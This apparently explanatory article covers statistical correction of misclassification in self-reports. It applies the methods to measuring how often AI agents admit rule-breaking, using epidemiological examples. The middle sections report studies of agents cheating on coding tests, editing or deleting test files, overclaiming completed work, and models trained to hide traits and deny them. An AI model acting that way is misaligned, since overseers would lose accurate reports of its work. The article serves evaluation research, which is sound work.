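Independent draws mix all four pairs in equal parts, so they understate the uncertainty in the first case and overstate it in the second. To build in a correlation, a program can draw two correlated random numbers, convert each to a percentile, and look up one in the prior for sensitivity and the other in the prior for specificity. Greenland says the hard part is deciding how strong the correlation should be. It probably helps most to ask what the team is unsure about, as in the two cases above.

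### What to do with impossible draws

By default, episensr deletes draws that imply negative counts, but it can instead keep them and set the counts to zero. In the running example, keeping them would put 40% of the results at zero, lower the median from 6.4% to 2.2%, and give an interval from 0% to 11.6%. The data and priors are the same in both cases, so the median is hard to interpret if an article doesn't report how it handled impossible draws.

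Deleting the impossible draws is better justified here. An apparent prevalence of 6% is evidence against a specificity well below 94%, as the previous section explained. Deleting those draws uses that evidence and gives the same result as a uniform prior from 0.94 to 1.

The rule is crude, however, because it rejects a specificity of 93.9% and fully accepts one of 94.1%, although 60 admissions are compatible with either once chance is taken into account. Drawing a new apparent prevalence each time makes this cutoff less sharp. The guide to episensr repeats a recommendation from Fox, Lash and Greenland to shift the priors upwards if more than 10% of draws are discarded. This is sound advice for a team that guessed "90% to 100%", since the survey has shown that the guess extended too low. But if the prior came from validation data, a large share of impossible draws may mean that those data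 disagree with the survey, and shifting the prior would only hide the disagreement.

### The full Bayesian version

A full Bayesian analysis also puts a prior on the true prevalence, π. It then weights every combination of π, Se and Sp by how well that combination predicts the observed number of admissions. The analysis needs no special rule for impossible values, because π stays between 0 and 1, and the worse a specificity fits the data, the less weight it gets.

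Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, give a compact version. The number of positive results is binomial with probability p*, calculated from π, Se and Sp using the earlier equation. The validation counts for sensitivity and specificity are also binomial, and π, Se and Sp all have uniform priors.

Lash and colleagues consider the simple simulation a good approximation to a Bayesian analysis in which only the error rates have priors, as long as those priors contain no values that conflict outright with the data. Greenland, citing MacLehose and Gustafson's *Is probabilistic bias analysis approximately Bayesian?* (2012), warns that once more than a negligible share of draws are impossible, the simulation's intervals no longer agree well with the Bayesian ones, whether or not the analyst discards those draws.

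In the running example, discarding impossible draws gives nearly the same result as a Bayesian update, even though 40% of the draws are impossible. The simulation gave a median of 6.4% and an interval from 0.3% to 11.7%. With a uniform prior on π, the Bayesian median is 6.2% and the interval is the same. Neither result includes sampling error. The results are close because any specificity above 94% can account for 60 admissions equally well with some value of π. The Bayesian weights on the remaining draws therefore differ only slightly, being 14% higher at a specificity of 94% than at 100%.

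The agreement depends on the uniform prior for π, which treats a prevalence of 90% as no less likely than one of 2%. Suppose earlier audits have led the team to expect that agents break the rules in about 5% of episodes, and the team uses a Beta(1, 19) prior to reflect this. The Bayesian median drops to 3.3%, with an interval from 0.1% to 11.0%. The simple simulation cannot use this knowledge. In this example, leaving out a prior for π has nearly the same effect as assuming a uniform one.

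### Why more survey data does not settle it

Neither method can determine the true prevalence from the survey alone, because the survey measures one number, p*, and the equation for p* has three unknowns. An apparent prevalence of 6% fits a population in which no agents break the rules and 6% falsely admit to it. If there are no false admissions, it fits equally well when 12% break the rules and half of them admit it, or when 60% break the rules and a tenth of them admit it.

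All three populations produce admissions at the same rate, so a larger survey would not help distinguish them. Statisticians say that π, Se and Sp are not jointly identified. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software for these methods, also notes that error rates in general cannot be determined from the observed data alone.

Running more episodes only makes p* more precise. If the team ran a million episodes instead of 1,000 and again found 6%, the interval in the running example would shrink from about 0.3–13% to 0.3–11.7%, and adding more episodes would not shrink it further. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, two people who start with different priors come closer to agreement as data accumulate. Here, someone who starts from the uniform prior for π would end up with a median of 6.2%, and someone who starts from Beta(1, 19) would end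 up with 3.3%, however many episodes they both observed.

Given a sensitivity of 50%, the survey rules out any prevalence above 12%, and it rules out specificities well below 94%. But within those limits, the priors determine the shape of the posterior distribution.

Gelman and Carpenter show how much this can matter, using a COVID-19 study from Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,330 residents, 50 (1.5%) tested positive for antibodies. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county's population, the study reported a prevalence between 2.5% and 4.2%. In validation, the test was correctly negative for 399 of 401 uninfected samples and detected 103 of 122 infections. When Gelman and Carpenter put these counts into the model above, they got a 95% interval from 0% to 1.8%. The interval reaches zero because 401 samples are too few to rule out a specificity of 98.5%, at which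 false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results.

The study later added more validation data, 13 experiments on specificity and three on sensitivity. Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates differ between experiments, which required a prior for how much they differ. The estimated prevalence ranged from 0% to 16% with a weak prior and from 0.1% to 2.1% with a stronger one, with a median of 1.6% in both cases.

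The 16% arises because there were only three sensitivity experiments, too few to show how much sensitivity varies. Under the weak prior, the test could therefore have missed nearly every infection in Santa Clara. Under the stronger prior, sensitivity in a new experiment would usually fall between about 78% and 87%, which is reasonable for a laboratory test. To defend such a narrow range for the self-reports of an unfamiliar AI model, a team would need evidence from many models. Thousands of validation episodes from one model would count as a single experiment for this purpose.

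### A test against a known answer

Corbin and colleagues tested how well these methods recover a true value. They took a New Zealand study of lung cancer in which the odds ratio for people who had ever smoked was 8.18, and treated that figure as the truth. They then relabelled 20% of smokers as non-smokers and 10% of non-smokers as smokers, giving a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The odds ratio fell to 3.08, with a confidence interval of 2.40 to 3.96, well below the true value.

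They then tried to undo the damage with several priors, some correct and some not. The medians and 95% intervals were:

| Prior means for Se and Sp | Simulation | Bayesian, vague priors elsewhere | Bayesian, informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 80% | 15.3 (4.8–48.2) | 18.5 (6.7–86.2) | 12.1 (5.7–35.4) |
| 80%, 90% (correct) | 8.2 (3.0–23.2) | 11.6 (4.4–48.5) | 8.0 (4.2–21.8) |
| 80%, 90%, wider priors | 9.1 (2.2–63.9) | 12.1 (3.6–64.5) | 7.1 (3.3–23.5) |
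| 90%, 99% | 4.1 (2.6–8.1) | 4.8 (2.9–18.5) | 4.5 (3.1–8.1) |

With correctly centred priors, the simulation recovered 8.18 exactly. On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, every median in the table is closer to the truth than the uncorrected 3.08. But the intervals are very wide, and even an analyst with the correct priors would have learned only that smoking multiplies the odds of lung cancer by between 3 and 23.

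The last row shows the effect of overconfidence. An analyst who thinks the smoking data are better than they are corrects too little, and two of the three intervals end just short of the true value, at 8.09 and 8.12, although the article's abstract states that these intervals always included it. Analyses that used a single fixed pair of rates did worse. A sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 100% gave an estimate of 3.96, with an interval ending at 5.54.

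Impossible draws also had a large effect. Among the men with lung cancer, 76% counted as smokers after the relabelling, so sensitivity had to be above 76%. Corbin and colleagues reset any lower draw to 77% instead of discarding it. Under the first prior they reset 88% of the draws, so the prior had almost no effect on the result. A sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 80% would make 98% of those men smokers, which is how the odds ratio reached 15.

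The Bayesian analysis was not always more accurate. With vague priors on everything except the error rates, it overestimated the odds ratio at 11.6, even when those rates were right. It came close to the true value when the analysts also supplied a prior for the odds ratio, but they centred that prior on 6.93 for women, which was already near the true value. A third method, which draws predictive values instead of sensitivity and specificity, never produces impossible values but depends even more on such a prior. Its median estimate was 4.8 with an assumed odds ratio of 3.5, 7.5 with 6.93, and 12.6 with 14.

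The test was also easier than a real analysis. Corbin and colleagues introduced errors into the data at the same rates for patients and healthy people, and the priors that worked were centred on the rates they had chosen.

### Two uses with language-model labels

Researchers have applied the method to the labels that language models give to text. In both cases below, the model judges text written by a person or another system, so the error rates don't measure how accurately a model reports its own conduct.

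In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) estimated how often British police deal with people who are mentally ill, homeless, or dependent on drugs or alcohol. They split 2,977 incident logs into 3,850 segments, had a small language model label them, and had people check the labels on 250 segments. In each of 10,000 rounds, a program resampled those 250, calculated how often the reviewers had changed each kind of label, and relabelled all the segments at those rates. The share of incidents with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, with an interval from 19.4% to 26.7%. The share with signs of homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, partly because the model had labelled any stay in a hotel or hospital as a sign of homelessness.

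This procedure uses the probability that a label is right, which works like a predictive value. Predictive values depend on prevalence, as the first section explained, but here the reviewed segments came from the same logs as the rest. The way Relins and Birks selected them may still bias the correction. Reviewers found signs of mental ill health in 5 of 131 segments where the model had found none, and the correction applied that rate to all such segments. But 91 of the 131 were in the sample only because the model had flagged them for drugs, alcohol or homelessness. If people with those problems are also more often mentally ill, the correction adds too many cases, and the interval doesn't reflect that error.

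*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, from October 2026, uses sensitivity and specificity directly. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and an automatic scorer labelled whether each answer made an unsupported claim. One follow-up prompt neutrally asked the model to reconsider, and another insisted that the thing existed. The scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7% of answers after the neutral prompt and 51.0% after the insistent one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points.

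To correct this, the study used 48 calibration answers for each prompt, with a second language model's labels as the reference. After the neutral prompt, the scorer flagged all 23 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 1 of the 25 other answers. After the insistent prompt, it flagged all 20 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 5 of the 28 others. The study turned these counts into beta distributions with a Jeffreys prior, so 23 out of 23 became Beta(23.5, 0.5), with a mean of 98% rather than a certain 100%. It then made 200,000 draws. The correction reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with a 68.5% probability that it was above zero and the interval of −15 to +20 points given in the previous section.

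The second model had also labelled every answer in the comparison, which gave a difference of 7.0 points with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The corrected difference was therefore somewhat too large, though its interval easily includes 7.0. More than 200,000 draws would not have helped, because the uncertainty came from having only 48 calibration answers. If the scorer had wrongly flagged one more or one fewer calibration answer after the insistent prompt, the corrected rate for that prompt would have moved by about two and a half points.

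## How the error rates of a self-report can be measured

The prompt comparison at the end of the previous section calculated its error rates from a second language model's labels, so any mistake in those labels also affected the correction. Every measurement of sensitivity and specificity needs a reference standard such as these labels, which is a separate record of which episodes involved the behaviour.

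### What a reference standard has to get right

Small errors in the standard can badly distort the measured rates. Suppose a reviewer catches every violation but also wrongly flags 5% of the episodes without one. If the true prevalence is 2%, the reviewer will flag 69 of 1,000 episodes, of which 20 contain real violations. Agents with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-admission rate of 5% would admit to violations in about 14 of the 69, so their sensitivity would appear to be 21%. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, warn of this bias and give the example of computer diagnosis, which looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as correct. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right.

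The standard also has to measure the same thing the agent was asked about. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges looked for any factual error in an answer, but the reference label recorded only whether the answer repeated one planted falsehood. Human reviewers checked 25 apparent false alarms and found that the judge had caught a different, real error in 22, the label was wrong in two, and one was unclear. Similarly, if a survey asked agents whether they broke any rule but the check covered only edits to the test files, a truthful admission of some other violation would be counted as false.

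An instrument's measured error rates can depend on the standard it is checked against. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Validation Studies on a Diabetes Case Definition* covers studies of a rule that identifies people with diabetes from administrative health records. The rule's sensitivity was 74–76% in studies that checked it against patient surveys and 84–92% in studies that checked it against medical charts.

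### Logs, tests and reviewers

The execution log is usually the best standard for checking self-reports about acts that leave a trace. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares what agents claim to have read with a record of which files' contents reached them. When an agent has not read everything, the study classifies its report by whether it explicitly and falsely claims full reading, admits the gap, or does not mention it. The record shows whether the agent saw a file, but not whether it should have, since searching selectively can be a legitimate way to do the task. The study also needs a language model to identify what each agent claimed.

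Hidden tests can reveal cheating that is not obvious from the log. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems along with test files that they could read and edit. They held back up to ten further tests per problem, because a program that only stores the answers to the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. The hidden tests made errors in both directions. Three of Claude's solutions passed every hidden test using a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, while some honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an edge case. An automatic check for changes to the test files also flagged Gemini for deleting them after it had solved the problem correctly, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up.

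In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) grades coding agents by test results and customer-service agents by database records, and calls both measures "reference standards, not ground truth".

Human review can consider context, but it is slow, so people tend to see only the suspicious cases. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 problems that an automatic method had flagged, spot-checked some of the others and assumed that the rest were clean. Cheating that every automatic method missed would count as honest work, so their prevalence estimate is a lower bound. With only 12 confirmed cases, one more miss would lower a detector's sensitivity by about 8 percentage points. On the nine or so problems where the tests were faulty or arbitrary, the human reviewer and the AI judge often disagreed, and Gabor and colleagues concede that there was usually a reasonable argument for the judge's view.

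A second language model can review every episode cheaply, but it may not be accurate enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested how well five models, acting as judges, could distinguish agents that had completed a task from agents that wrongly claimed to have done so. The study measured how often a judge would rank a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one, where guessing would score 50%. On one of the two benchmarks, no judge exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. Judges tended to treat a long sequence of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, whether or not those actions had changed anything.

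A judge that reads the agent's own account might also accept it uncritically. Li tested this by randomly showing or hiding the agent's final message, and detected no effect on how often judges accepted failed work. Judges might also favour models from their own family. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found mixed results. Compared with other judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was stricter on its own family's failures, while GPT-5-mini was more lenient towards its own family under one judging method but not clearly so across all six methods.

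### Models trained to have a known trait

A single log cannot show whether a model has a lasting tendency, such as a bias towards one country's interests. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular trait, often train it to deny that trait too, and use this training as the reference standard. They call such models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in laboratories.

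The weakness of this standard is that a model can behave as trained without knowing that it does. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to call the sky green might believe that it is green, or might only have learned to say so. The researchers examined seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If such a model denies its trait, the denial still lowers measured sensitivity, because the model does have the trait. But the denial is little evidence of how often a model that knew about its trait would deny it.

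Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training 13 models that mention the hidden trait in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. One model believes its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers discarded any run in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

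Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular. Showing that a model believes what it denies is already a form of lie detection, so the collection can only include lies that some method can detect. It would leave out the lies of a model that kept its belief out of its reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 82%, while the medians for three other detectors were between 50% and 65%. The researchers attribute part of the judge's lead to how they chose the cases.

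The circularity matters only when a team wants to separate lies from honest mistakes. To measure how often agents that edited a test file admit it, the team needs to compare their reports with the log, but doesn't need to know what the agents believed.

Specificity is easier to study, because the team can question models that nobody trained to have the trait. Cooney and colleagues put 40 questions about each of four traits to three such models:

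| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Steering users away from harming animals | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 20% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

"False" here means that nobody trained the trait into the model, though the model may still have it. Llama may well invent citations without being trained to. But its rates are almost the same for four unrelated traits, which suggests that it tends to answer yes to this kind of question whatever the content. Its answers also depended on small changes in wording, as when it answered yes to having a "hidden objective" but no to having a "secret objective". On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama made three false admissions, while Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models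 made none.

These differences are large enough to make a corrected estimate badly wrong. Suppose a team surveys Llama about a trait it does not have, and 20% of the answers are admissions. If the team uses the Qwen models' specificity of 98% and assumes a sensitivity of 50%, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.20 − 0.02)/0.48, or 37.5%, although the true prevalence is zero. Forty questions are also too few to establish a specificity of 98%, since even a model with no false admissions in 40 answers could have a false-admission rate of up to about 7%.

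Sensitivity is also unstable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) questioned 14 models trained to hide a trait. The average admission rate was 4%, 7% or 22%, depending on the instructions that preceded the question, and rates varied widely between traits. A control model with no implanted trait made false confessions that matched two of the 14 traits in up to 16.5% of answers.

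### Which episodes to check

Suppose the team has a good standard but can afford to check only 200 of the 1,000 episodes in the first section's table. Admissions look like the most promising place to find violations, so it checks 100 of the 215 admissions and 100 of the 785 denials:

| | Broke the rules | Kept the rules | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted it | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Denied it | 15 | 85 | 100 |

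Reading down the columns gives a sensitivity of 84/99, or 85%, and a specificity of 85/101, or 84%. The true values are 60% and 95%. The sample contains almost half of all admissions but only about one in eight denials, so it leaves out most of the hidden violations.

Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The rows are still valid because the team chose answers at random within each one, so it can scale them up to the whole survey. If 84% of the 215 admissions are true and 15% of the 785 denials are false, there are about 181 admitted violations and 118 denied ones. Sensitivity is then 181/299, close to the true 60%, and the same method gives a specificity of 95%. A team that checks only admissions can't make this correction because it doesn't know how many denials are false.

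A corrected sensitivity can be less certain than it looks. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an algorithm labels 100 patients as ill and 1,000 as healthy, and researchers check 50 from each group. Sensitivity appears to be 94% but falls to 62% after correcting for the smaller share of the healthy group that was checked, because three of the 50 supposedly healthy patients were ill, which corresponds to 60 in the full group. If two had been ill, the corrected sensitivity would be 71%, and if four had been, it would be 55%. The published 95% interval of 55% to 68% is therefore too narrow.

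Checking a simple random sample avoids the bias but may find very few violations. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.10² ≈ 92

episodes in which the agent really broke the rules. If 30% of episodes involve a violation, it has to check roughly 310 at random to find that many. If 2% do, it has to check 4,600. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one point takes about 750 honest episodes, though these are easier to come by.

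So far the team has drawn its validation cases from the survey itself, which is called internal validation. Apart from chance, the error rates then apply to the survey automatically. External validation takes the rates from other episodes, perhaps from another team's study, and Edwards and colleagues note that the correction is valid only if those rates are transportable, meaning that they also hold in the survey. The diabetes review shows that assuming this is risky even when the rule for identifying patients stays the same. It put the average sensitivity at 82% (95% interval 76% to 87%), but its predicted range for a single new study ran from under 50% to over 90%. A beta prior based on one study's counts leaves out this variation between studies.

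External validation lets a team create the cases it needs. Hui and Walter describe Greenberg and Jekel's suggestion to measure false positives in a group where the disease is rare and false negatives in one where it is common. Similarly, a team could set some tasks that offer no way to cheat, so that any admission of cheating is false, and others on which agents nearly always cheat. The results are useful only if agents answer questions about these artificial tasks as they would in the survey.

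### Two imperfect tests and no standard

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate the error rates of two tests without a reference standard, from only how often the tests agree and disagree. Statisticians call this latent class analysis, because each person's true state, or "class", is unobserved, or "latent".

The method applies both tests to everybody in two populations. In each population, the results fall into four groups: positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population gives three independent numbers, for a total of six. This matches the number of unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence in each population. One population would not be enough, because it would give three numbers for five unknowns.

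The equations work only under certain assumptions. The two populations must differ in prevalence, since otherwise the second adds no information, and each test must have the same error rates in both. The tests must also be conditionally independent. This means that among people who have the disease, the result of one test does not help to predict the result of the other, and likewise among people who don't. The share for whom both tests are positive is then

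Se₁ × Se₂ × π + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − π).

The equations always have a second, mirror-image solution. A prevalence of 30% with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% fits the data as well as a prevalence of 70% with a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 40%. The analyst has to rule one out by assuming, for example, that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 3% of the school group and 72% of the sanatorium group were infected, and that the tests had sensitivities of 96.6% and 96.9%. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the sensitivities were 97.0% and 96.7%.

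Precise estimates can require very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on planning a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 5 points this way would take about 50,000 samples.

### Pairing a self-report with a judge model

A team without a reference standard could treat the agent's self-report as one test and a judge model's reading of the log as the other, and apply both to two sets of tasks, one more tempting to cheat on than the other. This design is attractive because every step can be automated, but it depends on conditional independence, which Hui and Walter considered reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

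The agent and the judge are both language models trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The DeepSeek agent in the first section thought that the tests took priority over the written specification. An agent with that view would deny having broken a rule, and a judge that shared it would find nothing wrong in the log.

To see what this does to the estimates, suppose 300 of 1,000 episodes involve a violation. The agents admit 180 of them, the judge catches 150, and neither ever makes a false accusation. With no false positives, the method estimates the sensitivity of the self-report as the share of the judge's catches that the agents also admitted. If the misses are independent, the two lists have 90 episodes in common, and 90/150 gives the correct 60%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.39, the lists have about 119 in common:

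| | Truth | Estimate, independent misses | Estimate, correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of self-report | 60% | 60% | 79% |
| Sensitivity of judge | 50% | 50% | 66% |
| Episodes with a violation | 300 | 300 | 227 |

Because the two instruments miss some of the same violations, their estimated sensitivities are too high and about a quarter of the violations go uncounted. This error can't be detected from the data, because a model with six unknowns can fit six numbers perfectly even when its solution is wrong. Running more episodes would make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them. The tuberculosis estimates were safer, even though both tests were skin tests, because each test missed only about 3% of infections. Even if both had missed exactly the same infections, this could have raised the estimated sensitivities by only about three points.

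The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where it was the average correlation between two judges' errors, not between a judge's and a self-report's. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, a latent class analysis for panels of judges, and a simpler weighting scheme. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and an independent one.

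Choosing a judge from another developer should reduce the overlap in errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. But the correlation was also higher between more accurate models, so replacing a weak judge with a strong one may increase the overlap. Asking the agent twice can't replace a second test. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a model's repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested.

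With enough tests, statisticians can model the dependence between them. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests, four of them correlated, and found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimated error rates. They recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists. However, their simulation included one test that was independent of the other four, and a panel made up entirely of language models may not contain such a test.

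Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if models' errors can be correlated in any way, and there is no outside information on the models' accuracy, any prevalence from 0% to 100% fits the data. This holds however many models a team asks and however often it asks them. Later sections describe self-reports that agree with a judge's verdict, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models doesn't show whether they are both correct or share a mistake. A record of which files an agent opened is a better comparison for a self-report, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. However, a team that has such a record can often use it directly as the reference standard.

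## When error rates differ between the groups compared

Many surveys compare groups, for example to find out whether a new model cheats more often than an old one. Epidemiologists call a question's errors non-differential misclassification if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in every group, and differential misclassification if either one differs. The errors in the smoking survey in Georgia were strongly differential, because the survey identified a much larger share of the men who smoked than of the women who smoked.

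A team that validates its question on one model and uses the results to correct another assumes transportability, meaning that the error rates hold for both. New validation data can be costly, as Ross, Cole and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging External Validation Data*, so reusing old data is attractive. But the analyst may then have to deal with systematic differences between the old data and the new study.

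### Equal error rates shrink a difference

If two groups share the same Se and Sp, subtracting one group's equation for p* from the other's gives

p*₁ − p*₂ = J × (π₁ − π₂).

The false-admission rate cancels out, and the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J. With the first example's J of 0.55, a true gap of 20 points appears as 11. Ratios shrink as well. If one group breaks the rules in 4% of episodes and the other in 2%, their admission rates are 7.2% and 6.1%, so a twofold difference looks like an 18% one.

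The direction of the difference stays correct as long as J is positive, so a team that only wants to know which of two models cheats more could skip the correction if it has good reason to think the error rates are equal. *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* says that non-differential errors tend to dilute an effect, whereas differential errors can exaggerate or understate it.

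### Unequal error rates can reverse it

Suppose model A cheats in 10% of episodes and admits 80% of its cheating, while model B cheats in 20% and admits 30%. Both have a specificity of 98%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True cheating rate | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| True admissions | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| False admissions | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Raw admission rate | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10.0% | 7.2% |
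| Corrected with B's error rates | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| Each corrected with its own | 10.0% | 20.0% |

Model B cheats twice as often as model A but reports less cheating, so the raw count ranks the two models in the wrong order. With these figures, that happens whenever B's sensitivity is below 41%. If A and B were the old and new versions of one model, the survey would show an improvement even though cheating had doubled.

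Correcting both models with the same error rates can't fix the wrong ranking. The correction subtracts the same false-admission rate from both figures and divides both by the same J, so the model with the higher raw figure still has the higher corrected figure. It also widens the false gap from 2.2 points to 2.8 with A's rates and to 7.9 with B's. A larger survey would only make the team more confident in the wrong ranking. With 10,000 episodes per model, the 95% interval for the raw difference runs from 1.4 to 3.0 points in B's favour.

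Pooling the validation data doesn't help either. If the team checks a random sample of episodes from both models together, it will find an overall sensitivity of about 47%. Using that figure to correct both models' results gives the correct average cheating rate, 15%, but the separate estimates, 17.5% for A and 12.5% for B, are wrong.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a paper from May 2026 on AI judges, derives the size of the error. In the notation used here, correcting model B with A's rates shifts B's estimate by

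[π_B × (Se_B − Se_A) − (1 − π_B) × (Sp_B − Sp_A)] / J_A.

In the example this is 0.20 × (−0.50)/0.78, or −12.8 points, which takes B from 20% to 7.2%. When a behaviour is rare, even a small difference in specificity can badly distort the comparison. If B breaks a rule in 2% of episodes, J is 0.55 and B's specificity is two points lower than A's, the estimate for B is 3.6 points too high, an error almost twice the true rate.

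Human self-reports have produced a similar reversal, though between groups whose measured rates were nearly equal. *Ethnic variation in validity of classification of overweight and obesity* compares self-reported with measured height and weight in a large US health survey. Among women aged 20 to 59, 58.9% of African-American women and 49.0% of Mexican-American women were above the threshold for overweight according to their self-reports, compared with 64.0% and 65.1% when measured. The ten-point gap in the self-reports came entirely from a difference in reporting.

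### When analysts assume the wrong kind of error

Analysts usually have no separate error rates for each group, so they have to make assumptions about them. Johnson, Flanders and colleagues, in *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions* (2014), tested how a wrong assumption affects the results. They used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which Americans state their height and weight in an interview and staff measure both a week or two later. They estimated how strongly obesity is associated with diabetes in 8,123 women aged 18 to 49.

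The odds ratio between obesity and diabetes in women was 6.06 with measured obesity and 5.53, or 9% too low, with self-reported obesity. Among obese women, 92% of those with diabetes reported a height and weight that classed them as obese, compared with 83% of those without diabetes. Specificity was almost the same in the two groups, at 97% and 98%.

Johnson and colleagues then ran a probabilistic bias analysis as if they had no measurements. They took a likely sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% from five published studies, none of which gave separate figures for women with diabetes, and tested four assumptions. Assuming that women with diabetes report more accurately, which is roughly true, gave an odds ratio of 6.39. The other three assumptions were that the two groups had identical error rates, that their rates came from the same prior but could differ by chance, and that women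 with diabetes report less accurately. These three gave odds ratios 26% to 55% too high, which was worse than leaving the data uncorrected.

The published error rates were somewhat off, but more accurate ones would not have fixed the analysis, because the kind of misclassification assumed mattered more here than the exact rates. Applying NHANES's own overall rates, 84% and 97.8%, to both groups gives an odds ratio of 9.3. When Johnson and colleagues instead kept the roughly correct assumption about the kind of misclassification and used the rates from each of the five studies in turn, the odds ratios stayed between 6.15 and 7.11.

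None of the four analyses cast doubt on whether the link exists, because an odds ratio of 6 can shrink considerably and still indicate one. Errors can more easily change the conclusion when the effect is weak. Johnson and colleagues simulated a population with no link between exposure and disease, and made the exposure data 95% accurate for sick people and 90% accurate for everyone else. This produced an odds ratio of 0.75, as if the exposure protected people. A correction that assumed equal error rates in both groups moved the ratio further from the true value of 1, to 0.56.

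Drawing the error rates from a distribution doesn't account for differences between the groups if the program uses each draw for both. Suppose the team surveying models A and B knows only that sensitivity is between 30% and 80%, with every value equally likely. If the program draws one sensitivity per round and applies it to both models, A comes out worse in every round, which looks like certainty. If it draws a separate value for each model, B comes out worse in 22% of rounds (before sampling error). This is still a minority because the prior doesn't reflect that B is less candid, but the result no longer rules out the truth.

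### Why error rates change along with prevalence

The formula treats Se and Sp as constants, and a change in prevalence alone does not alter either. But a hospital has a larger share of sick patients than a general practice, and their disease is also more severe. Severe disease is easier to detect, so Se is higher in the hospital.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain the mechanism in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes. A test measures the value with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people who are close to the cut-off. The same is true of self-reported obesity. In *Accuracy and usefulness of BMI measures based on self-reported weight and height*, sensitivity for obesity was 83%, and most misclassified people had a body mass index within one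 unit of the category boundary.

If the whole population moves up the scale, more people have the disease and a smaller share of them are borderline cases, so sensitivity rises. A larger share of healthy people are just below the cut-off, so specificity falls. In simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, this shift changed each rate by about 30 percentage points. Both rates also depend on how people are distributed along the scale. At a prevalence of 20%, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when people were spread smoothly, but 98% and 99% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups. A study that recruits obvious cases from a hospital and healthy volunteers from elsewhere creates two such groups, so it overestimates how accurate the test will be in practice.

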